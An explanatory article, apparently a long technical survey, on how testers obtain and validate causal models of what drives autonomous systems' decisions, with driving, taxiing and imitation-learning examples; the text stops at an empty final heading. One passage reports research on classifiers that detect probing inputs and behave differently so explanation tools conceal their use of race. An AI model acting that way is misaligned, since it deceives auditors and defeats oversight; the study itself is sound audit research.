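# Validating causal models of how autonomous systems make decisions, for testing and certification

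## What a causal model of a system's decisions is, and why testers want one

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions from information about its surroundings, without a person choosing each step. Examples include driverless cars, drones that plan their own routes and camera systems that label what they record. In many of these systems, engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out the rules. A system whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from such training is a learned system. A causal model of a system's decisions (a decision model, for short) describes which information drives those decisions and how. Testers want one because they can try only a tiny share of the situations the system will meet, and they need some basis for judging the rest.

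The request for such models comes from military testing. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) urged testers to "obtain, verify, and validate models of what causally drives system decision-making". IDA is a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres and advises the US government on defence. The paper is a roadmap for testing that grew out of earlier IDA work, and it reports no experiment. In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) had already asked the underlying question of how anyone comes to trust a system's decisions across every situation it might encounter.

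### Networks, testers and certifiers

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable constants. Its inputs are numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. These pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many small units. A typical unit computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers that arrive from the layer before. The constants w₁ to wₙ are the weights (people usually count the offset b among them), and the result a is the unit's activation. The numbers that leave the last layer are the outputs: a steering angle, say, or the probability that an object is a pedestrian.

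During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, compares the outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ from input to input. This procedure does not tie any particular weight or activation to something a person would recognise, such as a kerb. Training scores only the outputs, so any way of getting the examples right is as good as any other.

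A tester finds out where a system performs well and where it performs badly within its operating conditions, the range of situations in which it has to work. Aviation and car standards call this range the operational design domain. A certifier is the authority that then decides whether anybody may use the system, and within what limits. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) compares this decision to a driving licence that covers cars but not motorcycles or big lorries. The certifier would license an autonomous system for the conditions that testing had marked out. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier et al., 2016), written for IDA, examined this kind of licensing earlier.

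Testers often lack access to a system's internal workings. To protect their algorithms, the military programmes that Porter and colleagues had dealt with refused to share information about how their systems made decisions or to let testers attach instruments. Even a system that its developer could fully understand was therefore a black box to testers, who saw only its inputs and outputs.

### What counts as a decision model

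The simplest decision model in the IDA roadmap is that of a pressure-activated landmine, which explodes when there is enough weight on its plate. Anyone who knows this can predict what the mine will do under a soldier, a cow or a child without testing each. The mine counts as autonomous under Porter and colleagues' definition because it "decides" based on its surroundings. Testers don't worry about it because everyone understands the decision.

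For a more complicated machine, the model may be an equation, a diagram, a decision tree or a few careful sentences. It has to name the information that matters and predict how the decision changes when that information changes. It may cover any of the three kinds of decision that Porter and colleagues distinguish: setting a goal, working out the current situation, and choosing the next action. How detailed it should be depends on its user. A tester who wants to interpolate between results needs more detail than a soldier who must decide quickly whether to switch the system on. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, listed four uses for explanations of behaviour: diagnosing faults, predicting behaviour, finding the limits of dependable performance, and giving human teammates grounds for trust. They expected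 each use to need a different explanation.

A decision model is a statement such as "the system seems to recognise cats by their ears and colouring", an example from Haugh and colleagues. It is easily confused with other things that go by similar names, including the network itself. A complete list of the network's weights fixes every output, so in a sense it is the perfect predictor, but a tester can only use it to run one situation after another. Haugh and colleagues point out that many tricky steps lie between a printout of the weights in layer 17 and the statement about cats.

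A simulator is also a model, but it represents the network's surroundings, such as roads, weather, traffic and the physics of the vehicle. The network under test runs inside it and makes its own decisions. The simulator supplies the situations but doesn't explain those decisions. The two kinds of model depend on each other, which Porter and colleagues call a catch-22. To judge whether a simulator is realistic enough, a tester must know which features of the world the network responds to, but if the network is a black box, the tester has yet to discover them.

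Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, use the term world-model for a system's own picture of the world, the database that its perception, reasoning and choice of action draw on. One entry might record a dog about 12 metres away at a bearing of 117 degrees. A decision model describes how such an entry comes about and what the machine then does with it. Either model can be wrong while the other is right. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect world-model, which conflicts with the facts, from an incomplete one, which agrees with the facts but omits something needed for good decisions. Their example is a car that brakes using traction feedback from its wheels and stores nothing about temperature or recent weather. All its data may be true, and it may still brake badly on ice. A decision model stating that the car's braking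 depends on wheel traction and ignores temperature would be correct, even though the car's world-model is incomplete.

### The car and the cliff

Porter and colleagues describe how a hypothetical driverless car could fail. In many parts of the world, a kerb, a pavement or a bank of earth rises at the edge of the road. If developers train and test the car only in such places, it may learn to respond to the rise. It will then appear to detect the edge of the road perfectly well, but it will drive off a cliff because the ground there doesn't rise.

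Structural causal models make the example exact. Such a model is a list of variables with one equation for each, and the equation states what sets that variable's value. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop the method.) Three variables are enough for the car, each either 1 or 0:

- E = 1 if the road ends just ahead
- R = 1 if the ground rises just ahead
- A = 1 if the car turns away

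The two rival decision models are then

Model 1: A := E

Model 2: A := R

The sign := means "takes its value from" and works in only one direction. Under Model 2, levelling the ground changes what the car does, but turning the steering wheel doesn't change the ground. One more equation, R := K × E, describes the countryside, with K = 1 where builders put a kerb or bank along the road's edge.

K was always 1 where the developers gathered their data, so R and E always had the same value in the recordings, and the two models gave the same predictions. E and R are confounded factors, meaning they vary together in the data. Testers cannot tell from observation alone which of them the car uses, even with another million kilometres of driving in the same district.

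Testers can distinguish the rival models with an intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. For example, on a test track or in a simulator, they can remove the rise at a place where the road really ends. This intervention is written do(R = 0), which means that R := 0 replaces the equation for R and everything else stays the same. The rival models then make different predictions, as they also do if testers lay a low hump across an open road.

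| Situation | E | R | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0 | 0 | drives on | drives on |
| Road's edge with a kerb | 1 | 1 | turns away | turns away |
| Road's edge at a cliff, or with the rise removed | 1 | 0 | turns away | drives on |
| Hump across an open road | 0 | 1 | drives on | turns away |

Observing level ground and making the ground level can give different probabilities that the car turns away. In the developers' data the ground was level only on open road, so P(A = 1 | R = 0), the share of level-ground moments at which the car turned away, is zero under both models. If testers intervene to make the ground level, the probability becomes P(A = 1 | do(R = 0)). This is still zero if Model 2 is true, but if Model 1 is true it equals P(E = 1), the share of moments at which the road really ends.

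These equations simplify real networks, which receive pixels and laser returns rather than E. A car that fits Model 1 must be responding to some combination of signs, such as the end of the asphalt or the drop beyond it, that accompanies the road's edge nearly everywhere. A network may also use several cues at once and weight them differently by day and by night. Ruling out Model 2 therefore does not establish Model 1. In another of Porter and colleagues' examples, the car finds the edge by the painted line, which works on any marked road, with or without a cliff, but fails on gravel.

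Testers of autonomous systems worry about "discontinuities", points at which behaviour suddenly changes for no visible reason. Under Model 2, the car responds to elevation at the cliff as it always has, and its behaviour seems discontinuous only because the tester expected something else. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to treat a discontinuity as evidence against the decision model they had believed in, and to pick tests for which rival models predict different behaviour.

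### Why a tester has to infer

Suppose twenty factors might affect the car (light, rain, road surface, traffic and so on) and a tester tries each at only three levels. That gives 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about 110 years. Real factors have more than three levels, and their order in time also matters.

The Department of Defense (2018) wrote in a strategy for testing autonomous systems that testing all possible states and input ranges is unachievable. In its guidebook on systems that contain AI, the Department of Defense (2025) wrote that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output.

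Engineers never tested every combination for ordinary machines either. They test some and infer the rest. With 20 factors, a statistician might assume that performance varies smoothly and model it with a linear and a quadratic term for each factor and one interaction for each pair. That model has 1 + 20 + 20 + 190 = 231 constants, which a few hundred well-chosen tests could estimate. So few tests are enough only because of the assumptions. One assumption, which test plans seldom state because it seems so natural, is that the listed factors are the ones the system responds to.

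In aircraft testing, aerodynamics tells a test team which quantities govern flight and roughly where the limits lie, so the team can fly near the limits and infer that the aircraft is safe inside them and will fail beyond them. Porter and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imprecise measurement, imperfect execution and unrecorded conditions, and hardly at all to doubt about what causes what. Aerodynamics also carries over from one aircraft to the next, but testers have no comparable science that carries over from one neural network to another. Two systems that do the same job may use quite different information, and a tester who fills the gap with common sense is making the risky assumption that the machine decides as a person would.

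On the kerbed roads, a team that believes Model 1 could carefully vary the road's edge, testing straight and curved edges, wet and dry, in sun and at dusk. The car would pass every test, and the statistical error bars on "detects the road's edge" would be very narrow. But the results would describe the car's response to kerbs, because every edge tested had one. Error bars measure scatter in the data and don't account for the possibility that the tester varied the wrong thing.

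Sparrow and colleagues are more pessimistic about the statistics than the roadmap that followed. They hold that the space of possible situations is too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage, and that random sampling also fails because nobody knows how often each situation will occur in service. Porter and colleagues hope to keep the usual statistical tools by first confirming which factors matter. Their approach requires a network's behaviour to depend on few enough factors for a compact model to predict it, and neither group could settle by argument whether it does. If the behaviour depends on thousands of weak cues, a compact model will predict it badly and support only limited inferences. Even a model that passes its tests leaves part of the coverage problem unsolved. Model 2 implies that the other factors make no difference, and testers can check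 that only at a sample of points.

Porter and colleagues ask only that a model be useful and correct enough for the inferences somebody wants to draw from it, not that it be complete. The alternatives they see are exhaustive testing, which is impossible, and accepting a risk of unknown size. Some engineers would answer that a long enough record of good behaviour is itself evidence. The difficulty has persisted since 2020. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists black-box components, and their unknown performance in untested scenarios, among the problems.

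### From obtaining a model to accrediting it

The roadmap's process has the abbreviation OVVA, for obtain, verify, validate and accredit, with an early evaluation between the first two steps.

How a tester obtains a causal model depends on how the system was built. If engineers assembled it from parts with readable inputs and outputs, the tester can get much of the model from the design. If it is one large trained network, the tester has to run experiments or analyze the network's internals. Showing that a system will obviously fail takes far less evidence than showing that it meets a high standard, so Porter and colleagues put an initial evaluation before the more demanding work. For example, an expert who learns that a car finds the road's edge by its painted line can predict without a track test that it will fail on gravel roads, which have no such line. If the car has to spend much of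 its time on such roads, it goes back to its designers.

Models that pass the filter go on to verification and validation. The tester derives predictions from the model and compares them with the real system's behavior, first in simulation and then in live trials. The simulation results also support limited permission to run the live trials safely, and the tester then uses the live results to check both the decision model and the simulator. Porter and colleagues expect several rounds of this, with failures that show either that the model specifies the wrong information or that it is too simple. An unexpected result counts against the model only after testers have ruled out more ordinary causes, such as a broken sensor. Tests can refute a model but cannot prove it, however many predictions succeed. The benefit comes later, in performance and certification testing, where the tester varies the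 factors in the model and can defend the inferences between test points.

Test teams normally look for where performance turns bad, but Porter and colleagues want them to look for where predictions fail. They hold that unpredicted good behaviour damages confidence in untested cases as much as unpredicted bad behaviour does. Suppose a team has settled on Model 2 and expects the car to run over an artificial cliff edge, but the car stops. Nobody is hurt, but the team no longer knows what the car responds to and has no basis for predicting what it will do at the next cliff. Bad behaviour that the model predicts is easier to manage, since operators can keep the car off mountain roads. The claim seems right as a point about inference, but it would be a poor rule for ranking test results by urgency, because an unforeseen crash and an unforeseen stop have very different consequences.

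Porter and colleagues present all this as a framework, leave the technical methods to later papers, and say little about the last step, accreditation.

### Verification, validation and accreditation in simulation practice

The terms verification, validation and accreditation come from simulation. The US Department of Defense gives official definitions in Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification is the process of determining that a model or simulation accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. Validation is the process of determining how accurately it represents the real world, from the perspective of its specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

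NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) defines the first two almost identically. It does not define accreditation; its nearest term is "accepted use", the successful outcome of assessing whether a model is sufficient for a proposed use.

Both documents assume a written description, software built from it, and a real thing that the software imitates. Verification compares the software with the description, and validation compares it with the real thing. A program that correctly implements a wrong formula for air resistance passes verification but fails validation.

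Porter and colleagues' roadmap distinguishes verification from validation differently. In it, testers verify that the decision model adequately explains the system's behaviour, and validate that it does so in realistic conditions. The two steps differ only in how realistic the conditions are. By the official definitions both are validation, because both compare the model with the real thing it represents, which is the network at work. A practical reason for the roadmap's usage, though the roadmap does not spell it out, is that testers usually work out a decision model after the fact, so they have no developer's description to check it against.

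The following definitions for decision models stay close to the roadmap and keep some of the official sense. Verification is checking, under controlled conditions, that the decision model is well specified and matches what the network computes. Validation is checking that the model's predictions hold in realistic conditions, accurately enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an authority's decision that people may rely on the model for a stated purpose. To verify Model 2, a team would feed the network pairs of recordings that are identical except that one lacks the rise, and check whether the output depends on the rise. To validate it, the team would compare its predictions with the car's behaviour on real roads, in uncontrolled weather and traffic. An authority might then accredit Model 2 for deciding which roads to close to the car.

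Under the Department of Defense instruction, a model is accredited only for a specific intended use. A model good enough for closing roads may be too crude for setting a safe speed. Validation is also limited to certain inputs. NASA defines a model's domain of validation as the region of inputs over which its responses agree well with the data chosen for comparison. Predictions outside that region are extrapolations, however well the model has done inside it.

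### A correct model of a bad method

Porter and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a "good" decision model. It can mean that the model describes the system correctly, or that the way of deciding it describes is a good one. In the cliff example, Model 2 correctly describes how the car decides, but that method will kill the passengers. Model 1 describes an excellent method that this car does not use. The landmine's decision model is about as accurate as a model can be, and anyone can infer from it that the mine cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one.

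Experiments on the system can settle whether the model is correct, but whether the method is good depends on the task and the operating conditions. To judge the method, Porter and colleagues suggest asking experts, running quick low-fidelity simulations, or comparing it with a method that has already worked, including the ways animals and people perceive. Their process carries a small risk because the initial evaluation judges the method before anyone has verified the model. If Model 1 is wrong, the expert may rely on it to reject a safe car or, worse, approve a dangerous one. The later steps are meant to catch a wrongly approved car, but nothing in the process would catch a wrongly rejected one.

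Certifiers need the answer to both questions to be yes. Tate wants them to be confident about how the system will behave in untested situations because it is "consistently acting for the right reasons". To have that confidence, they must know the system's reasons and judge them to be right. His example is a vehicle that hits a tree. It may have failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it as a tree, lacked the information that trees are impassable, planned a bad path around it, or hit it to avoid something worse. These cases look alike from outside. The first four are faults in different parts of the system and need different repairs, while the fifth may not be a fault.

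Sparrow and colleagues faced the same problem with a real case, the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but taken no evasive action. The investigation was still under way when they wrote, so they could only list possible explanations: the system mistook her for a harmless object such as a plastic bag, misjudged her position relative to the road, calculated that she would be out of the way in time, or left the response to the human driver because it raised so many false alarms. If the last explanation was correct, the car behaved as its designers intended, and an accurate decision model would have shown the danger in the design before anyone drove the car.

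A system can use the right information in a sensible way and still perform badly, because of a programming error or too little training. Porter and colleagues therefore treat a decision model as the beginning of assurance and leave the rest to testing.

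## Obtaining a model by experimenting on inputs

Testers who cannot look inside a system can set up a situation, record what the system does, then change one thing and record again. Porter and colleagues call this model induction, a term from the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Systematic testing gradually produces a map from inputs to outputs, which serves as a first decision model.

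### A designed experiment, step by step

The tester begins by listing candidate factors. Porter and colleagues want the list to include the information that changes the right decision, which experts on the task can name, and the conditions that make the decision hard, which experts on the system can name. For the car and the cliff, the list might include the end of the road (E), the rise in the ground (R), the painted line, the light and the rain. It should also include factors that should not affect the decision but usually accompany those that should, as the rise accompanies the end of the road.

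Next, the tester varies the factors independently of each other. E and R always matched in the developers' recordings, but a simulator can easily produce all four combinations. Twenty factors have too many combinations to test them all, even at two levels each, so statisticians use screening designs. A Plackett–Burman design needs only 24 scenes for twenty factors, and any two factors appear in each of their four combinations exactly six times. However, the estimate for each factor is partly mixed up with interactions between the others.

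The tester then estimates the effects, usually by fitting an equation such as

A = β₀ + β₁E + β₂R + β₁₂ER + error

where A = 1 if the car turns away. On the developers' data E, R and ER are always equal, so only the sum β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂ can be estimated. The four simulated scenes separate the constants. For a car that responds only to the rise, β₂ is 1 and the others are 0.

The last constant, β₁₂, measures the interaction. Suppose the car turns away when it detects either the rise or the end of the road. Then β₁ and β₂ are both 1 and β₁₂ is −1, because the two together still produce only one turn. A tester who varied the rise only at places where the road ends would see no effect and wrongly rule out the rise as a cause.

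Each scene needs several runs because simulators are rarely perfectly repeatable. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) worked with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which pedestrians move at random even when the random seed is the same. Their scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average. At that rate, running 24 scenes ten times each would take about 52 hours.

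Finally, the tester predicts the car's behavior in some new scenes and examines the wrong predictions. If scenes match on every listed factor but the car's behavior in them differs by more than the simulator's randomness explains, the list is probably missing a factor. The tester then adds a candidate factor and runs a smaller experiment.

### The shadow on the runway

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied much the same steps to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A handwritten controller converts these two estimates into steering commands. Boeing gave the university team the network without describing the training images,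 so the team had no hint of where the gaps in those images were.

In the flight simulator X-Plane, the team varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, and it had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

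Plots of performance against each factor showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning. It also veered off the runway if it started roughly 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where the airport map showed another runway crossing. It was erratic on cloudless afternoons too, which was surprising because the images are bright then and TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared images and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it, and that the shadow is much fainter under cloud.

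Rerunning the cloudless scenes with X-Plane's shadows switched off eliminated the afternoon fluctuations. This intervention, do(shadow = 0), is impossible on a real airfield, where a passing cloud would remove the shadow but also change the light. The result also shows why a list of influential factors is not a decision model. The hour strongly affects TaxiNet's steering, but the network does not receive the time as an input. A tester who concluded only that steering is worse at 2 pm would probably make wrong predictions for a runway that points in another direction.

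Fremont and colleagues attribute the morning failures to dim light and the failures at the crossing to hidden markings. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the shadow's effect is stronger because the effect disappeared when the team removed the shadow.

In another intervention, the team bypassed the network and gave the controller the aircraft's true position and angle. Every failed case then passed, so the network's estimates were at fault, not the controller. Retraining the network on a wider range of scenes, with no more images than before, raised the pass rate to 82% and removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Adding images of the crossing raised the pass rate to 86%, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there.

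### Causal testing and causal search

TaxiNet's testers could set every factor they studied. Often a tester has only logs, or wants the effect of something nobody can set directly. Then common causes get in the way. Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of road type T, which affects both a car's target speed V and its distance D from the centre of the lane. If cars go slowly on bends and also drift there, the raw data may suggest that low speed causes drifting. The remedy is to compare speeds within each type of road and then average over the types:

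P(D | do(V = v)) = Σₜ P(D | V = v, T = t) × P(T = t)

Foster and colleagues use this kind of adjustment in a procedure called causal testing. The tester draws a graph with an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another, and collects runs, which can come from ordinary logs. For each test, the tester specifies a treatment, an outcome and the expected effect. The test fails if the estimated effect, given its confidence interval, is inconsistent with the expected one. The graph is a strong claim, since each missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

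One experiment tested whether changing the car affects how well a driving agent drives. It used two agents trained on driving data and two "privileged" agents, programs that receive the road layout and the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. Each agent drove the same routes in a Lincoln and in a much smaller BMW Isetta. The outcome measure was a penalty multiplier of 1 for a clean run, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Both trained agents had trained only in the Lincoln, and their multipliers were about 0.11 lower in the BMW, with confidence intervals that excluded zero by a wide margin. A decision model of these agents should therefore include the vehicle. It is still unclear which property of the vehicle matters, perhaps the camera's view or the response to steering.

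One privileged agent drove slightly better in the BMW, by 0.013, which was puzzling because it had never trained in either car. The effect was real but came from the test set-up. Foster and colleagues found that in some scenarios the car started out already committing an infraction, for instance just in front of a red light, and that this happened less often with the smaller BMW.

Adjustment doesn't always improve an estimate. In another test, Foster and colleagues estimated how many seconds of real time CARLA needs per simulated second. The amount of traffic affects both real time and simulated time, but the logs omit it. They therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Their instrument was route length, and they divided its effect on real time by its effect on simulated time. They then checked the result against runs in which they knew the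 traffic. The instrument's median error was 0.31 seconds, while an estimate that ignored traffic was off by 0.001 seconds. A tester who could not recover the missing variable would not know which estimate was closer.

Giamattei and colleagues use causal models to search for failures. Their method, CART, starts from a database of past runs and infers a causal graph from the statistical dependences among the variables. It then selects an input, such as the weather, computes the model's prediction for each possible value, and simulates only the scene predicted to be most dangerous. It adds the result to the database and repeats the cycle.

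The study tested CART on Pylot, a driving system based on neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. It covered 16 inputs and six safety requirements, and took 4,457 tests and 676 hours of computing. After learning from only 50 random runs, the causal model predicted how close new runs would come to violating the requirements, with an error of 5% to 6%. The machine-learning models in SAMOTA, the closest rival method, had an error of about 15%, though they ranked scenes by danger slightly better.

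In two-hour sessions that began with 100 past runs, CART found 13.65 violations on average, the best version of SAMOTA found 9.45, and random testing found 5.25. In separate sessions aimed at violating as many different requirements as possible, CART found violations of three of the six requirements in the median session, and the other methods found violations of two. With only 39 runs to start from, CART was not significantly better than random testing at this. No method found a violation of the requirement on distance from pedestrians.

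These are good results for a bug-hunting tool, but the graph is not a decision model, because it connects the scene to what happened to the whole car. Collisions with other vehicles came mainly from high target speed, bad weather and a vehicle ahead. This could mean that the network detects vehicles late in the rain, or that wet roads lengthen braking distances. To find out which, someone would have to bypass the network, as the TaxiNet team did.

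Learning the graph from data is also fragile. Most algorithms for this assume that the data include every common cause of any two recorded variables, and many can only narrow the answer to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Use in Autonomous Embodied Systems* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) reports that many of these algorithms struggle with data from driving agents. A tester who sets all the inputs at random does not need to learn the graph, because no input can then be a common cause of another input and the outcome, and simple averages give the causal effects.

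Another objection to learned graphs, from Foster and colleagues, is that they describe the system as it is, bugs included, whereas a test needs the intended behaviour for comparison. This is a fair point about testing, but the purpose of a decision model is to show how the system actually behaves.

### Surrogates and their fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to reproduce a network's outputs, and it doesn't require the tester to settle the causal questions first. The usual score is fidelity. For a network f, a surrogate g and n sampled inputs,

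fidelity = (number of inputs for which g(x) = f(x)) / n

The score compares the surrogate with the network and ignores the right answer.

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around one input at a time. For an image, LIME blanks out random patches, records the network's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per patch. It measures fidelity by the squared error over the copies, giving more weight to those closest to the original. The paper's best-known demonstration used a classifier deliberately trained on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Of 27 students who knew some machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier when they saw only its results, and 3 did after LIME showed them the patches of snow.

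SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by Lundberg and Lee (2017), divides one output among the inputs with a formula from game theory. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the set, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known. The answer depends on how the software fills in the unknown ones.

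Suppose a car that responds only to the rise, R, is at a kerb where E = R = 1. Let p be the share of moments spent at a road's edge. If the software fills in missing inputs from matching recordings, knowing E is as good as knowing R, so v is 1 in both cases. E and R then each get (1 − p)/2, which gives half the credit to E even though the car ignores it. If the software fills in each input independently, E gets 0 and R gets 1 − p, which is correct. SHAP values always sum to the difference between this output and the average one, so the total is 1 − p either way and cannot show which division is correct.

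Filling in features independently produces inputs that never occur in practice. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked artificial, so the explanations pointed to that feature instead of race.

Other surrogates cover a system's whole behaviour. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that turns a neural network trained as a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) into a decision tree. The tree controls the game or robot for a while, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and the algorithm fits a new tree to the enlarged data. The algorithm gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The paper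 evaluates the trees mainly by how well they perform, and in the video game Pong a tree matched the network's perfect score. The aim was a tree that could replace the network and was simple enough for mathematical proofs. If the network stays in the vehicle, the tree's good score doesn't show that the two choose actions on the same basis.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps, need a different surrogate. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses automata, which consist of a few states and rules for moving between them. The algorithm tries sequences on the network, builds an automaton that agrees with the answers, and looks for a sequence on which the two differ. It uses the network's memory values in this search, so it isn't purely a black-box method.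 Fidelity is the share of test sequences that the network and the automaton classify alike. The disagreements were often more informative than this score, because they showed that some networks with perfect accuracy on their test sets misclassified short, simple sequences.

A model can have high fidelity on sampled inputs and still get the causes wrong. Suppose a tester uses recordings from kerbed roads to fit the rule "turn away where the road ends" to the car that responds to the rise. The rule's fidelity is 100%. If one road edge in a thousand is a cliff, fidelity at the edges is still 99.9%, although the rule contains the wrong cause. The road's end and the rise almost always occur together in the sample, so the two factors are confounded and the inputs that would expose the error are rare. A fidelity score is much stronger evidence that the model has the right causes if the tester computes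 it on scenes in which the factors varied independently.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to its influence on the output. In the basic version, influence is the size of the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the change in output per tiny change in the pixel. For some years, people commonly took these maps to show what a network was using.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This should drastically change any saliency map that depends on what the network has learned. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant with crisp outlines, kept producing almost the same picture, much as an edge detector would.

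In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) intervened on video games. In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and people had concluded that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. When the researchers moved the brick pattern sideways, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel as it should have if they were right.

Later work showed that noisy maps can pass the randomisation test for the wrong reasons, but the case against reading maps causally has become stronger. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of networks, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how changing an input affects the output. They found that repeatedly running the network on changed inputs can answer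 such questions better. A map can still suggest candidates for the tester's list.

### Driving networks that learned the wrong cause

Driving networks can learn the wrong causes. Many learn by imitation, where developers record an expert's observations and actions and train the network to predict the actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts continued braking very well, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is on, and then never start to brake on the road.

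They reproduced the effect by adding information about the previous action to standard control tasks and video games. In Pong, they drew it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks with this information predicted held-out expert actions better than networks without it, but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cited earlier driving results by Wang and others in the game GTA-V. A network that received the car's recent path had lower prediction error than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989). But it drove about 145 units of distance against 269, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. A tester who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the network that drove worse.

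Their remedy is also an experiment. With n factors there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to work with any of these sets, with the other factors hidden. They then find the right set by having the network drive with different sets, or by asking the expert about situations where the sets lead to different actions.

Researchers dispute whether causality is the right diagnosis. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that de Haan and colleagues mistake covariate shift for a causal problem. In covariate shift, the network's own actions lead it into situations the expert seldom met. The paper argues that simple imitation eventually finds the right rule if the network observes everything relevant and the data cover every situation, but that a hidden common cause would defeat imitation even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable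 Confounding* (2025) describes the brake light as a case of such confounding, in which the hazard that made the expert brake is the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. The disagreement affects the choice of training method more than it affects testing, because a tester can cover the light and see whether the car still brakes.

Planners can also score well with hardly any information about the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera or laser data, using the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and past path, plus a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, the network predicted the human driver's path with about 20% less error than the best camera-based systems.

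This alone does not prove that the larger systems ignore their cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested that more directly in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They used a leading planner that receives both camera images and the car's speed. Corrupting the images changed the planned path little, but falsifying the speed made it badly wrong. About three quarters of the nuScenes drives go straight ahead, so speed is nearly always enough to predict the next few seconds, though not when a child steps into the road.

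### The simulator has to contain the answer

Most of these experiments need a simulator, so Porter and colleagues' catch-22 applies here too. The simulator must already contain the factors that the tester is using it to find.

Real recordings from the same kind of sensor avoid the problem for a system that only labels what it receives. They do not work for a system that chooses its own view, such as a drone that may fly round an object it cannot identify to get a better angle, because no recording contains the pictures it would have taken. Porter and colleagues conclude that such a system needs either live trials or a simulator that responds to its actions.

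Some military programmes scan a whole test range with lasers so that the simulator contains everything at that site. Scanning takes great effort, the simulation may run slower than real time, and a single range includes few of the conditions found elsewhere in the world. Live trials are slow and expensive, and someone must first decide that the untested machine is safe enough to run.

What a tester finds can depend heavily on the simulator. The TaxiNet team found the shadow problem because X-Plane draws shadows. If they had started with a simulator that doesn't, the afternoon results would have looked steady and they would have had no reason to investigate shadows. A tester can reduce this risk by treating the simulator's own features as factors, switching shadows, reflections or road texture on and off to see which ones change the network's behaviour. Those features must then be realistic,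 and the tester can spend less effort on the rest. However, this method cannot reveal the influence of features that the simulator lacks.

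## Obtaining a model from the network's internal computations

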